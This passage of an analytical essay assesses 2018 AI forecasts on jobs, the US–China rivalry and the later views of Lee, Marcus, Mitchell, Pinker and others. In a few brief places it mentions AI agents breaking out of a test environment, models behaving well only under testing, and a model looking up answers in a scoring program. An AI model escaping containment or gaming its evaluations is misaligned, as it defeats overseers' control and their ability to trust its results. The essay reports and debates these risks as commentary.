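The book sorts jobs with two charts, one for physical and one for mental work, which the blog post *Is Your Job AI-Proof?* describes. Both charts ask how much a job involves dealing with people. The physical chart also asks whether the job needs dexterity in unpredictable surroundings, and the mental chart whether it needs creativity or strategy. Combining the two gives four groups:

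| | Routine or predictable work | Creative, strategic or dexterous work |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly social** | "Human Veneer": bartender, schoolteacher | "Safe Zone": psychiatrist, home-care nurse |
| **Not very social** | "Danger Zone": dishwasher, entry-level translator | "Slow Creep": plumber, construction worker, entry-level graphic designer |

In "Human Veneer" jobs, machines do much of the work while a person deals with the customer. Lee expected doctors to end up in a similar position, with AI making the diagnosis and the doctor explaining it kindly. "Slow Creep" means machines will take over the work gradually.

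The charts show both well-paid and badly paid jobs at risk. Lee expected AI to replace radiologists and stock traders as well as telemarketers and truck drivers. The risk can also vary within a profession. *10 jobs that are safe in an AI world* (DSC, 2018) quotes a list in which Lee says top criminal lawyers have nothing to fear because they have to win a client's trust and persuade a jury, but he expects AI to take over document review, contracts and small cases. He doesn't explain there how anyone would become a top lawyer without first having been a junior one.

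Pinker expected automation to be much slower. At the end of the chapter that Popular Science adapted, he granted that people would lose jobs to machines but said the jobs "won't be eliminated that quickly". He quoted a 1965 NASA report that called man the cheapest all-purpose computer "that can be mass-produced by unskilled labor". He also thought people would have plenty to do until robots were building schools and caring for the elderly, and that governments could match unemployed people with work that needed doing.

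Pinker and Lee disagreed even about how hard it would be to automate dishwashing. Lee put dishwashing jobs in the "Danger Zone", while Pinker thought it would be easier to build a machine that drives a car than one that unloads a dishwasher. Pinker better understood how hard it is for a robot to handle wet plates of different shapes. But nearly all his examples were physical tasks, so they gave office workers little reason to feel safe.

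### Paying people to care for each other

Lee's proposed remedy came partly from his own life. Doctors diagnosed him with advanced lymphoma in 2013. AI and Faith quotes his admission that he had treated his life as an optimization algorithm, spending just enough time with his wife and daughters to keep them from complaining. He came to think that love mattered more than work and was the one thing people could offer that machines could not.

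He therefore disliked universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. Such a payment replaces lost wages but not a lost sense of being useful, and he told IEEE Spectrum that many people without work would become depressed or turn to drugs. He thought retraining and shorter hours would help but would not be enough in the long run.

He suggested a "social investment stipend", a respectable government salary for people who do one of three things:

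- care work, such as bringing up small children or looking after aging parents;
- community service, such as running after-school programs or recording old people's memories;
- education, from job training to classes that turn a hobby into a career.

The stipend would pay people for useful work they now do for nothing, which is a good idea whether or not AI causes mass unemployment. If 20% of American workers, about 33 million people, each received $30,000 a year, it would cost about $1 trillion annually. Lee hoped the wealth that AI created would cover this, but he left open how to fund the stipend. Somebody would also have to check that people really were looking after their parents, and having to fill in forms to prove it might undermine their sense of dignity.

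### The American labor market in 2026

The ten to twenty years Lee predicted end between 2028 and 2038, so it is too early to say he was wrong, although in 2024 he still stood by a forecast that AI would displace 50% of jobs by 2027. But some sign of the crisis should be visible by now, and the signs are small.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with about 1.6 million total US layoffs in a typical month. The count leaves out companies that stop hiring, but Goldman's broader estimate from June is also small, at a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. At that rate, it would take about 120 years to eliminate a tenth of American jobs, the low end of Lee's forecast.

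Companies also don't always give the true reason for a layoff, and some may blame AI because it looks better than weak sales. The count varies widely from month to month. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May, by another firm's count, and for only 1,265 in October.

Companies are generally keeping the workers they have but hiring few new ones. In the fall of 2026, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record. Wages were growing at about 3.5% a year, which Goldman called subdued. Lee had expected AI to hold wages down, but slow hiring can also do this when it has other causes.

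Slow hiring hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job. Unemployment is now higher among young tech workers than among tech workers in general. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study from August that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI about 19% below a comparison level. This is the strongest evidence for Lee, because a loss of that size would matter a great deal if it spread to older workers. Among people who lose a job to technology, however, those aged 35 and over seem to be hit hardest, and finding another job takes about five weeks longer, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

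One reason for the small effect is that most companies don't use AI yet. The Census Bureau's survey found it in 25% of US workplaces, but in more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of employees use it at least weekly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes an earlier Census study in which about two thirds of the firms using AI mainly used it to help people with their tasks. Only 2% reported job cuts because of it.

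Lee's "plain old inertia" may be stronger than he allowed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich whose meat shrinks while the bun grows, because people do less of the main task and more checking and supervising. The writer Richard Hanania lists eight reasons, beginning with "To have people to boss around," why a manager might keep employees whose reports a machine could write.

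Goldman thinks the losses are only delayed. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the bank's economist Joseph Briggs that AI could displace up to 9% of workers if it eventually raises productivity by 15%. Companies have tended to automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Low layoffs in a fairly healthy economy are therefore weak evidence about what companies will do in the next recession.

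Even so, Briggs's 9% is much less frightening than Lee's 10–25%, because a displaced worker can find another job. Suppose 9% of workers lose their jobs evenly over ten years and each is out of work for six months. About 0.9% then lose their jobs each year, which adds only about 0.45 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Unemployment would reach Lee's figures only if most displaced workers stayed out of work for years. That could happen if AI learns the new jobs as fast as people do, but there is no sign of this in the 2026 labor market.

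### The jobs AI reached first

Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs. Lee had warned customer-service workers in 2017, but he put even entry-level graphic designers in the "Slow Creep" group. Lee also thought truck drivers, fast-food workers and radiologists were in serious danger, but Goldman does not name them.

AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring has been in construction. Goldman estimates that the data-center boom has added 319,000 more construction jobs since 2022 than the normal trend would have. These jobs will end when the buildings are finished, but for now the boom provides work for many of the people Lee expected AI to replace eventually. His view that workers would be protected in jobs that require dexterity in unpredictable places has held up well.

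Lee underestimated AI's ability to do creative work. In 2017 he told Quartz that "Art and beauty is very hard to replicate with AI". His *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch*, written during the pandemic, lists creativity first among the human skills that AI "cannot master". He thought of AI as a tool for optimizing a measurable result, such as the number of loans that borrowers repay, and nobody can measure a good drawing that way. But a network can learn to draw from millions of pictures without anyone defining what makes them good. And much paid creative work, particularly at entry level, calls for something competent and quick, such as a picture for a company newsletter, which rarely needs to be original.

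Programming was vulnerable because it is well suited to training by trial and error. Lee expected AI to create jobs for AI engineers and data scientists, and it has, but AI can now also do much of the routine programming that beginners used to be hired for.

This matters for Lee's advice as well as his forecast. He suggested to Quartz that some people should switch to the humanities and the arts, and in Noema's *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income* he recommended creating as many creative jobs as possible because "Only humans can create". Someone who followed that advice and retrained as a graphic designer would have entered one of the first occupations to lose work to AI. Lee had warned of this danger himself, telling IEEE Spectrum that many displaced workers would "learn the wrong job, and get displaced again".

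## The claim that US–China competition will shape AI

Half of *AI Superpowers* is about jobs. In the other half, Lee argues that China is catching up with the United States in AI and may overtake it, and that the two will leave every other country far behind. He based both this forecast and his doubts about superintelligence on the premise that AI research had produced one great breakthrough, deep learning, and he saw no sign of another. If he was right, nobody was about to build a superintelligent machine, and the advantage would go to whoever was best at applying what was already known.

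### From discovery to implementation

Lee compared deep learning to electricity. After Thomas Edison harnessed it, thousands of engineers found uses for it without needing his talent for invention. Lee thought AI had likewise moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. A country now needed plenty of data, determined entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a supportive government, and he believed all four favored China.

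Data mattered most in Lee's argument. In *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2018, he estimated that Chinese companies had three to four times as many users as American ones and learned three to four times as much about each user, because people in China did nearly everything by phone. Even beggars held up codes for passersby to scan. Together the two figures imply 9 to 16 times as much data, which Lee rounded to a tenfold difference. According to Liang Yin's review for the Thinking Ahead Institute, Lee also held that a few mid-level engineers with much more data usually build a better system than a world-class expert.

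Lee called China's entrepreneurs gladiators. More than 5,000 companies there copied the American discount site Groupon, and Meituan survived only by improving its product and business model faster than the others. By July 2020, Yin notes, Meituan was worth $130 billion and Groupon just over $500 million.

Lee conceded that the United States had about ten times as many of the world's top thousand or so AI researchers as China. But he thought China had more of the next hundred thousand, and far more of the million people who know enough to build a product.

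In July 2017, Beijing announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Less than two months earlier, AlphaGo had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie, which Lee calls China's "Sputnik moment" in an excerpt from the book. He thought the plan worked by signaling to everyone that AI was a priority, more than through money. As a result, banks became more willing to buy AI software, and one province built a highway with sensors that communicate with self-driving cars.

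Within a year, MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) disputed the most important part of this argument. China's WeChat had 1.1 billion users, but Facebook had 2.3 billion because it drew them from all over the world. If a Chinese company has just under half as many users and learns three to four times as much about each, its advantage is less than twofold. Lee had told IEEE Spectrum that Google's data from Estonia might not help it in India, so rich data about similar people could be worth more. That argument is stronger for an app that recommends restaurants than for face recognition, since a system trained on a billion Chinese faces may struggle in Norway. MacroPolo also thought American companies and hospitals kept more accurate and better organized records. China's lead in certain kinds of data did not amount to a general advantage in AI.

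### The four waves

Lee divided the uses of AI into four overlapping waves and scored the balance between the US and China in each. Brown (2021) summarizes Lee's forecasts in *The Four Waves Of AI*.

| Wave | What the AI does | Balance in 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Learns from clicks and purchases what to show each user | 50–50 | 60–40 to China |
| Business | Finds patterns in company records, such as which loans will go bad | 90–10 to the US | 70–30 to the US |
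| Perception | Recognizes faces, speech and surroundings | 60–40 to China | 80–20 to China |
| Autonomous | Moves and handles things, as in self-driving cars and fruit-picking robots | 90–10 to the US | 50–50 |

It is unclear what these percentages measure, so nobody can check them exactly, but the general directions were mostly right.

**Internet.** China plausibly had a slight lead by 2023. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, became the world's most downloaded app largely because its software chose videos so well. In a late 2025 talk reported by VentureBeat, Lee still expected Chinese companies to put AI into consumer products faster than Meta or YouTube. American companies have since found millions of users for their personal agents, so neither country is far ahead in this wave.

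**Business.** The United States kept its lead, and Lee said in 2025 that it would clearly stay ahead because Chinese companies weren't used to paying for software by subscription. This matters because American developers spend the subscription money on research.

China used computer vision, speech recognition and translation more widely than the United States, partly because its government installed cameras across the country and, according to MacroPolo, used face recognition to track the Uighur minority. But many of the cameras could not run AI, and the 80–20 estimate of China's lead in perception AI was probably too high.

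Lee predicted that the United States and China would be evenly balanced in autonomous AI. This was roughly true by 2023, when Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China were both running driverless taxis in a few cities. He has since put China ahead in affordable humanoid robots because it has cheaper manufacturing and investors willing to pay for hardware, though he thought Americans could still come up with the best research ideas.

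This is a respectable record for a five-year forecast. But ChatGPT, which changed the industry more than anything else in those five years, doesn't fit into any of the four waves, so someone who predicted all four balances correctly still might not have known which country would lead in AI.

### What language models changed

Large language models made the kind of data Lee valued most much less important. Anyone can copy much of the text they need from the public web, and records of a billion people's lunch orders are of little use for training a model to write. The models' later training by trial and error produces its own data. In 2019, MacroPolo had pointed to game-playing programs that learned from simulations and suggested that such methods could make data less valuable, and advanced chips and research talent more valuable.

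Research also mattered again. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, more than a year before Lee's book came out. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee said that his premise of no "deep learning 2.0" might "very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if a new breakthrough came. He was right about the United States, but his forecast rested on the mistaken premise that no breakthrough would come.

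Lee's reason was that the field had seen only one true breakthrough in 62 years. At that rate, the chance of another within ten years is about 15%. But a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. By the usual statistical standard, one breakthrough in 62 years is compatible with a ten-year chance of anything from under 1% to nearly 60%. Lee relied on the same weak inference in his essay *The Four Waves of A.I* (2018), where he put general AI "dozens of big breakthroughs" away.

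By early 2025 Lee's prediction looked poor. The Wire China, a business magazine, cited an estimate that China's AI sector was a quarter the size of America's and about as large as Britain's. It also repeated a story, which its source called apocryphal, that a senior Chinese official had phoned Lee to ask why the Americans had come up with ChatGPT if China was the AI superpower.

### Chips and borrowed answers

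Training a leading language model takes a huge number of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. Lee knew that AI needed computing power but did not include it among his four factors. It is now the main thing the US government tries to keep from China.

The United States has not restricted chip exports consistently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as having expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China if the government got 25% of the money, Fortune (2026) reported. The following month, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials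 stopped refusing such sales by default and began to judge them case by case.

Chinese companies had also found a way around the controls by using chips in data centers abroad, such as in Malaysia, instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H200s supply. Data centers already above that limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

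The controls have slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them. An adviser to the research organization RAND told The Wire China that the controls had mostly raised costs, and that Chinese companies had learned to get similar results with less computing power.

Another way to save computing power is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that Chinese organizations were using American models in this way with growing sophistication. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor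 among several.

Distillation resembles the copying that Lee defended. He argued that Chinese companies learn by copying before they innovate, and that Silicon Valley was wrong to look down on it. But distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

The best Chinese models are now some months behind the best American ones, but China leads among models that anyone can download. Lee said in 2025 that the ten highest-rated of these were all Chinese. In December 2026 Amazon released an American alternative called Ergo, but The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests. Developers in each country also borrow from the other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent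 American developers who build products on Chinese models.

Lee was right that the United States and China would lead and that other countries would trail far behind. This was less obvious in 2018, because Britain, Canada and France all had excellent researchers. He was also right that China had the engineers and companies to keep up. But he was wrong about what the two countries would need most and which of them would be ahead.

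### "This is not a new Cold War"

Lee insisted that the two countries were not enemies. "This is not a new Cold War", he writes in a passage quoted in A Plus magazine's review of the book, though he admits that the word "superpowers" in his title suggests otherwise. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that American investors funded American companies to make products for rich countries, while Chinese investors funded Chinese companies to make products for China. In such "parallel" markets, one country's growth takes nothing from the other.

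That was a fair description of payment apps, but not of an industry in which both sides want the same chips and train on each other's models. Lee also weakened it by speaking of Sputnik and of "a global race to see who can implement faster" (Fortune, 2018). Brookings observed that during Trump's first presidency people invoked the Cold War almost daily and often described AI as an arms race.

Lee also made an early argument against regulation based on the idea of a race. American truckers wanted the government to forbid tests of self-driving trucks on highways. Lee told IEEE Spectrum that if it did, "the only outcome is that China will catch up" and then export the trucks to everyone else. He was talking about jobs, but others have applied the same reasoning to safety. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* argued that the greatest risk of AI was that China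 would win, and that American companies should therefore build it as fast as they could. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, including some about safety, on the grounds that the country was in a race and its companies needed freedom from burdensome rules to win it.

Other people conclude from the same rivalry that the two governments should make agreements. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Russell, met in Beijing and recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated to avoid nuclear catastrophe even during the Cold War. They proposed limits on AI, including bans on AI systems copying themselves without human approval or seeking power. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not limit how powerful either country's AI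 may become.

The sensible conclusion depends partly on how bad it would be to come second. Suppose each country can either be careful or rush. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the chance of a disaster that ruins both countries is 2% if both are careful, 15% if one rushes and 20% if both rush. A country that rushes alone takes the lead; otherwise each has an even chance of leading. Leading is worth 100 points and a disaster is worth zero.

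| Value of second place | Your choice | Your score if the other is careful | Your score if the other rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Be careful | 88 | 68 |
| 80 | Rush | 85 | 72 |
| 20 | Be careful | 59 | 17 |
| 20 | Rush | 85 | 48 |

If second place is worth 80 points, each country does best by being careful, as long as it trusts the other to be careful too. If second place is worth only 20, each does best by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither rushed (59 points instead of 48). In that case trust isn't enough, and an agreement will hold only if each side can catch the other cheating. Describing second place as a catastrophe in effect lowers its value, which makes rushing look sensible even to someone who believes in the danger.

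Lee doubted that anyone could restrain AI in this way. He told IEEE Spectrum that countries had controlled nuclear weapons because the technology was secret and extremely expensive, whereas college students were starting companies with AI. That contrast is much weaker for today's most powerful systems, which need enormous data centers full of chips that few companies can make, so governments have something to count and inspect. The error in his forecast also weakens his case that restraint is impossible. Distillation and downloadable models partly support his case, since they let others follow the leading developers at much lower cost.

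Worrying about China is compatible with worrying about misaligned AI, though the two compete for attention, and a politician who worries mainly about China has a reason to resist anything that slows American companies down. Amodei warns about misaligned AI and also argues that the United States has to win the race and that export controls are essential for slowing China down. A country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and fix a dangerous model, as OpenAI did for a few weeks in 2026. This helps only if the leader uses some of its lead for safety, and each week of delay puts that lead at greater risk when a rival is catching up.

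Rivalry probably makes misalignment more dangerous, because it rewards developers for releasing or relying on systems before they understand them. Lee has come to fear something similar, though he worries more about flaws that people could exploit than about machines with their own goals. At the 2025 conference he said he was less afraid of self-aware AI than of criminals and of a race that pushes companies to work so "fast and furious" that their products are full of holes. He expected "some terrible event" to serve as a wake-up call.

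## What the authors said and did after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the six authors reacted differently. Lee founded a company to build language models, and in late 2025, after running it for more than two years, he warned about AI companies racing each other. Marcus went to the US Senate to ask for regulation. Mitchell told an audience in Toronto that AI was not an existential threat. Davis and Shane tested the new systems, and Pinker continued to defend the arguments of 2018.

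### Lee's own language models

Lee started 01.AI in Beijing in 2023. He had written in 2018 that nobody had an engineering route to AGI, but the company's stated mission was to make AGI accessible and beneficial to everyone. In November 2023 it released Yi-34B, a language model that anyone could download. The model scored very well against similar models, and investors valued the company at more than $1 billion. 01.AI had trained Yi from scratch, but developers soon noticed that its network design was almost the same as that of Llama, a model that Meta had given away, and Lee had defended this kind of copying in his book.

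The company had good engineers and a famous founder, but the cost of training leading models kept rising. In early 2025, 01.AI stopped training the largest models and moved part of its team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba. It began selling business software built on models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Lee said that only the biggest companies could afford to keep training giant models. He had not included computing power among the four factors he expected to decide the contest between China and the United States, but its cost forced his own company to change course. He could fairly answer that 01.AI now follows the book's advice to apply a breakthrough instead of making one.

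Lee came to think AGI was worth working toward, but his view of the dangers changed much less. He stood by his forecast of job losses and did not come to share Bostrom's fear of AGI. He still worried more about criminals and careless companies than about machines with goals of their own.

### Marcus asks for regulation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that the letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The letter also drew heartfelt criticism from people who work on AI policy, and exposed a conflict between those most concerned about the harm AI was already doing and those most concerned about more powerful AI in the future.

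Marcus belonged mainly to the first group but signed the letter anyway, as did Russell, Bengio and Musk. "The letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right," he told Reuters. He explained in his newsletter that he still did not consider language models a path to AGI. He was worried about mediocre AI, which is unreliable but has huge numbers of users and more and more access to the world.

On May 16, 2023, Gary Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He compared the new systems to bulls in a china shop, powerful and hard to control. He called for a safety review before a model's wide release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. He also wanted an agency that could monitor models after release and recall them, public money for AI safety research, and an international body to coordinate that research.

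A person can consistently belittle a technology and want strict rules for it. Most safety rules apply to products that nobody considers intelligent, and a product that often fails needs them more than one that doesn't. The amount of harm also depends on how many people use the product. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one answer out of 10,000. If 1,000 people each ask it one question a day, it gives one dangerous answer every ten days. If 100 million people do, it gives 10,000 a day. If the error rate halved while the number of users grew tenfold, there would still be five times as many dangerous answers. Some harms don't even require the AI to be reliable. A swindler who sends a million fake messages can make money even if most of them are unconvincing.

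Marcus developed this case in *Taming Silicon Valley*, which MIT Press published in September 2024. The book describes a dozen dangers of existing AI, none of which requires superintelligence. They include political disinformation, fake pornography of real people, defamation, cybercrime, bias and the use of artists' work without permission. Marcus demands that companies disclose what data they train on and pay for the damage their products do, that independent scientists take part in oversight, and that governments set up a specialized AI agency. He suggests that the public consider boycotting generative AI until companies behave better.

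These rules would also help somewhat against misalignment. But a review before release would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026, because the company had not released them. A model that behaves well only during testing could also pass the review. Someone who fears superintelligence would therefore want rules for training and internal use, which matter less if the main danger is a faulty product.

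In 2025 Marcus wrote that his estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity had risen from about 1% to about 3%, partly because he thought Musk was developing it recklessly. He considered a catastrophe that killed a great many people, but not everyone, much more likely. Three percent is below the median answer in the surveys of AI researchers, but it is still far above the risk of death that people accept when they fly.

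### Marcus against the "Doomers"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false stories about his career. Marcus thought Coxon had usefully revealed what people inside the companies believe, but told readers not to worry about the scenario Coxon described.

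He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He says they are not yet superintelligent but presumably will be one day. He disputes when that will happen and what superintelligent machines would do. His main objection is that a machine with the motive and the intelligence to kill every last person would still need a way to do it, and he has never seen anyone from the other side explain well how it could. He calls the attempt in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* weak and unconvincing, although he thinks the book has a lot going for it as a call to take AI risk seriously.

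The usual reply is that you can be confident a chess champion will beat you without knowing which moves the champion will play. The better player nearly always wins at chess, but Marcus doubts that exterminating eight billion people spread across the planet is that kind of contest, and he thinks those who expect it know nothing about how war works. He is right that extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. But a permanent machine takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived.

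Marcus also accuses the "Doomers", his word for people who expect AI to kill everyone, of helping the companies they fear. He argues that whenever they make this prediction, investors hand over billions more, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful. As an example of their talent for publicity, he mentions "the Pause letter", which he had signed himself. He also says that no safety work they have paid for has produced a working solution to the core problem. He is right about superintelligence, but the method that grew out of the backflip experiment did make language models more useful and better behaved. Investors also had other reasons to put money into AI, such as its hundreds of millions of users.

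Marcus has continued to call for AI regulation. On September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, he argued on American public television that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reports that researchers and lawmakers wanted stronger safeguards because of growing concern about models getting out of control, while Trump said the United States could not afford to lose its lead over China.

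*Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) returned to a question Marcus had debated in March 2023. He listed much the same harms as in his book, but added a wave of computer break-ins that some people were calling "Black October". He noted that effects on employment had been more modest than some had expected.

Marcus has also predicted since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He reasoned that companies using similar methods and data could not keep a lead over one another and would have to compete on price. On November 13, he wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that prices had fallen and profits remained elusive, while Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models alone had reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. Three days later, after technology shares had dropped sharply, he wrote in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) that the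 bubble seemed to have popped.

His forecast of a price war was good, but it is weak evidence about what language models can do, because an industry can lose money on a product that works, as airlines often have. The forecast is also in some tension with his complaint that alarm has made the AI companies rich and powerful, though both can be true as long as investors cover the losses.

### Mitchell and the Munk Debate

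Mitchell's best-known public appearance after ChatGPT was the Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped organize the pause letter, defended the motion, and Mitchell and LeCun opposed it. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction was speculation and distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. LeCun expected engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they had with airliners.

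| | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

Under the Munk rules, the side that gains votes wins, so Mitchell and LeCun won by gaining three percentage points, even though nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The result is hard to interpret because the motion included no threshold for how likely the threat had to be. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably have voted either way.

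Her writing from the same period was more cautious than her argument in the debate. In an article published in March 2023, she and David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, examined the arguments over whether language models understand language. They cited a survey in which language researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. This was a change of emphasis from her book, which had described a single "barrier of meaning" between machines and people. In a 2024 essay in *Science* on the nature of AGI, she wrote that long-term scientific research, rather than media debates or people's intuitions, would have to settle what the term means.

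Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an August podcast interview, reports Mitchell's view that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" and that scientists lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they too can't simply ask their subjects what they can do. She also discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with its hoof. A psychologist discovered that the horse was watching the questioner, who unintentionally relaxed when it reached the right number. It had taken a shortcut, as the network that looked for blurry backgrounds did a century later. Researchers exposed the shortcut by having people ask the horse questions whose answers they did not know. Mitchell's group does something similar when it asks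 a model to use a rule in five different ways.

In March 2026 the writer Benjamin Riley interviewed Melanie Mitchell for *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026). She said it was surprising how fast AI had taken off. She still didn't think language models had the models of the world that people use to cope with novelty. In 2019 she had suspected that a machine needs a body to be intelligent, but she was now "agnostic" and said only that a body makes learning more efficient. She had also written in 2019 that human-level AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". In the interview she gave no date and listed the timing among the many things people disagree about.

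Mitchell told Riley that she was frustrated by famous people who claim that AI systems are sentient, devious and scheming, because politicians believe them and base policy on those claims. She has a point about sentience, for which there is little evidence, but "scheming" is harder to dismiss. If a model looks up the answer in the scoring program and then says that its user would not have wanted this, the user needs to know, whether or not the model has intentions in the human sense. Lawmakers can regulate what a system does without deciding what goes on inside it.

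She also worries about dangers that don't involve scheming. She told Riley that in the 1960s and 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum foresaw many of today's problems, warning that people would treat machines as human, trust them too much and let them do too much of their thinking. Her own book has a similar message, and the experience of hundreds of millions of chatbot users has made it more relevant.

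### Davis and Shane keep testing

In the summer of 2023, Davis and Scott Aaronson wrote 105 original math and science problems at high-school and college level. They gave the problems to GPT-4, which could use one of two add-ons for exact calculation. The add-ons helped a great deal, but GPT-4 often failed to give them the problem in a useful form. The hybrid that answers the question about McDonald's has the same weakness.

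Davis gave the same problems to OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. He reported that it did significantly better but was still far from perfect, and that it often failed on problems about how objects are arranged in space. He was testing the kind of knowledge that he and Marcus had wanted to write into machines as axioms about containers and liquids. A fixed set of problems is better evidence than the amusing single failures he and Marcus had long collected, because it can show improvement as well as failure.

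Shane continued the blog AI Weirdness, now experimenting with ChatGPT instead of the small networks that had named paint colors. When Shane asked for pictures of animals made of keyboard characters, ChatGPT produced shapeless results and confidently described them as the animals requested. In 2023 a program meant to detect AI writing rated a passage from Shane's book as very likely machine-written. Shane advised readers not to use such programs for anything important, since a teacher might rely on one to accuse an honest student. The humor still comes from machines being less clever than they appear, but the people most at risk are now those who trust them, and a machine no longer has to be as simple as a worm to cause harm.

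### Pinker and the magic potion

Pinker discussed ChatGPT with the *Harvard Gazette* in February 2023. He was impressed by its prose but gave an example of its lack of common sense. When he asked whether a woman who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. had been alive at noon, it answered that this had not been specified. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's forecast from the same interview, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, has since grown exponentially, and current models answer the noon question correctly.

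The following month Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker about the danger of misaligned AI. Hanania had argued that intelligence has diminishing returns. For example, a machine twice as good as a person at analyzing politics might predict an election only slightly better, because so much depends on accidents. He also wondered whether years of arguing with people who deny that IQ tests measure anything had led some defenders of the tests to think of intelligence as one scale from insects through people to machines. Pinker agreed that people were treating intelligence as a magical potion that can do anything if you have enough of it.

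Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a harsher passage, in which Pinker calls discussions of AI and extinction "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI and the history of technology. He complains that people worried about AI build a long chain of reasoning and keep adding dubious assumptions. This is a fair warning, since five independent assumptions that each have an 80% chance of being true have only a 33% chance of all being true. But a 33% chance of extinction would still be terrifying, so Pinker also has to show that some of the assumptions are very unlikely.

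Pinker had a friendlier and more revealing conversation with David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. They both believe in progress and both reject the usual fears of AI. They also agreed that the need for slow experiments makes a runaway superintelligence implausible. But Deutsch thinks AGI is certainly possible, and argues for it in three steps:

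1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any physical object can.
2. The brain is a physical object.
3. Some program would therefore give a computer everything the brain can do.

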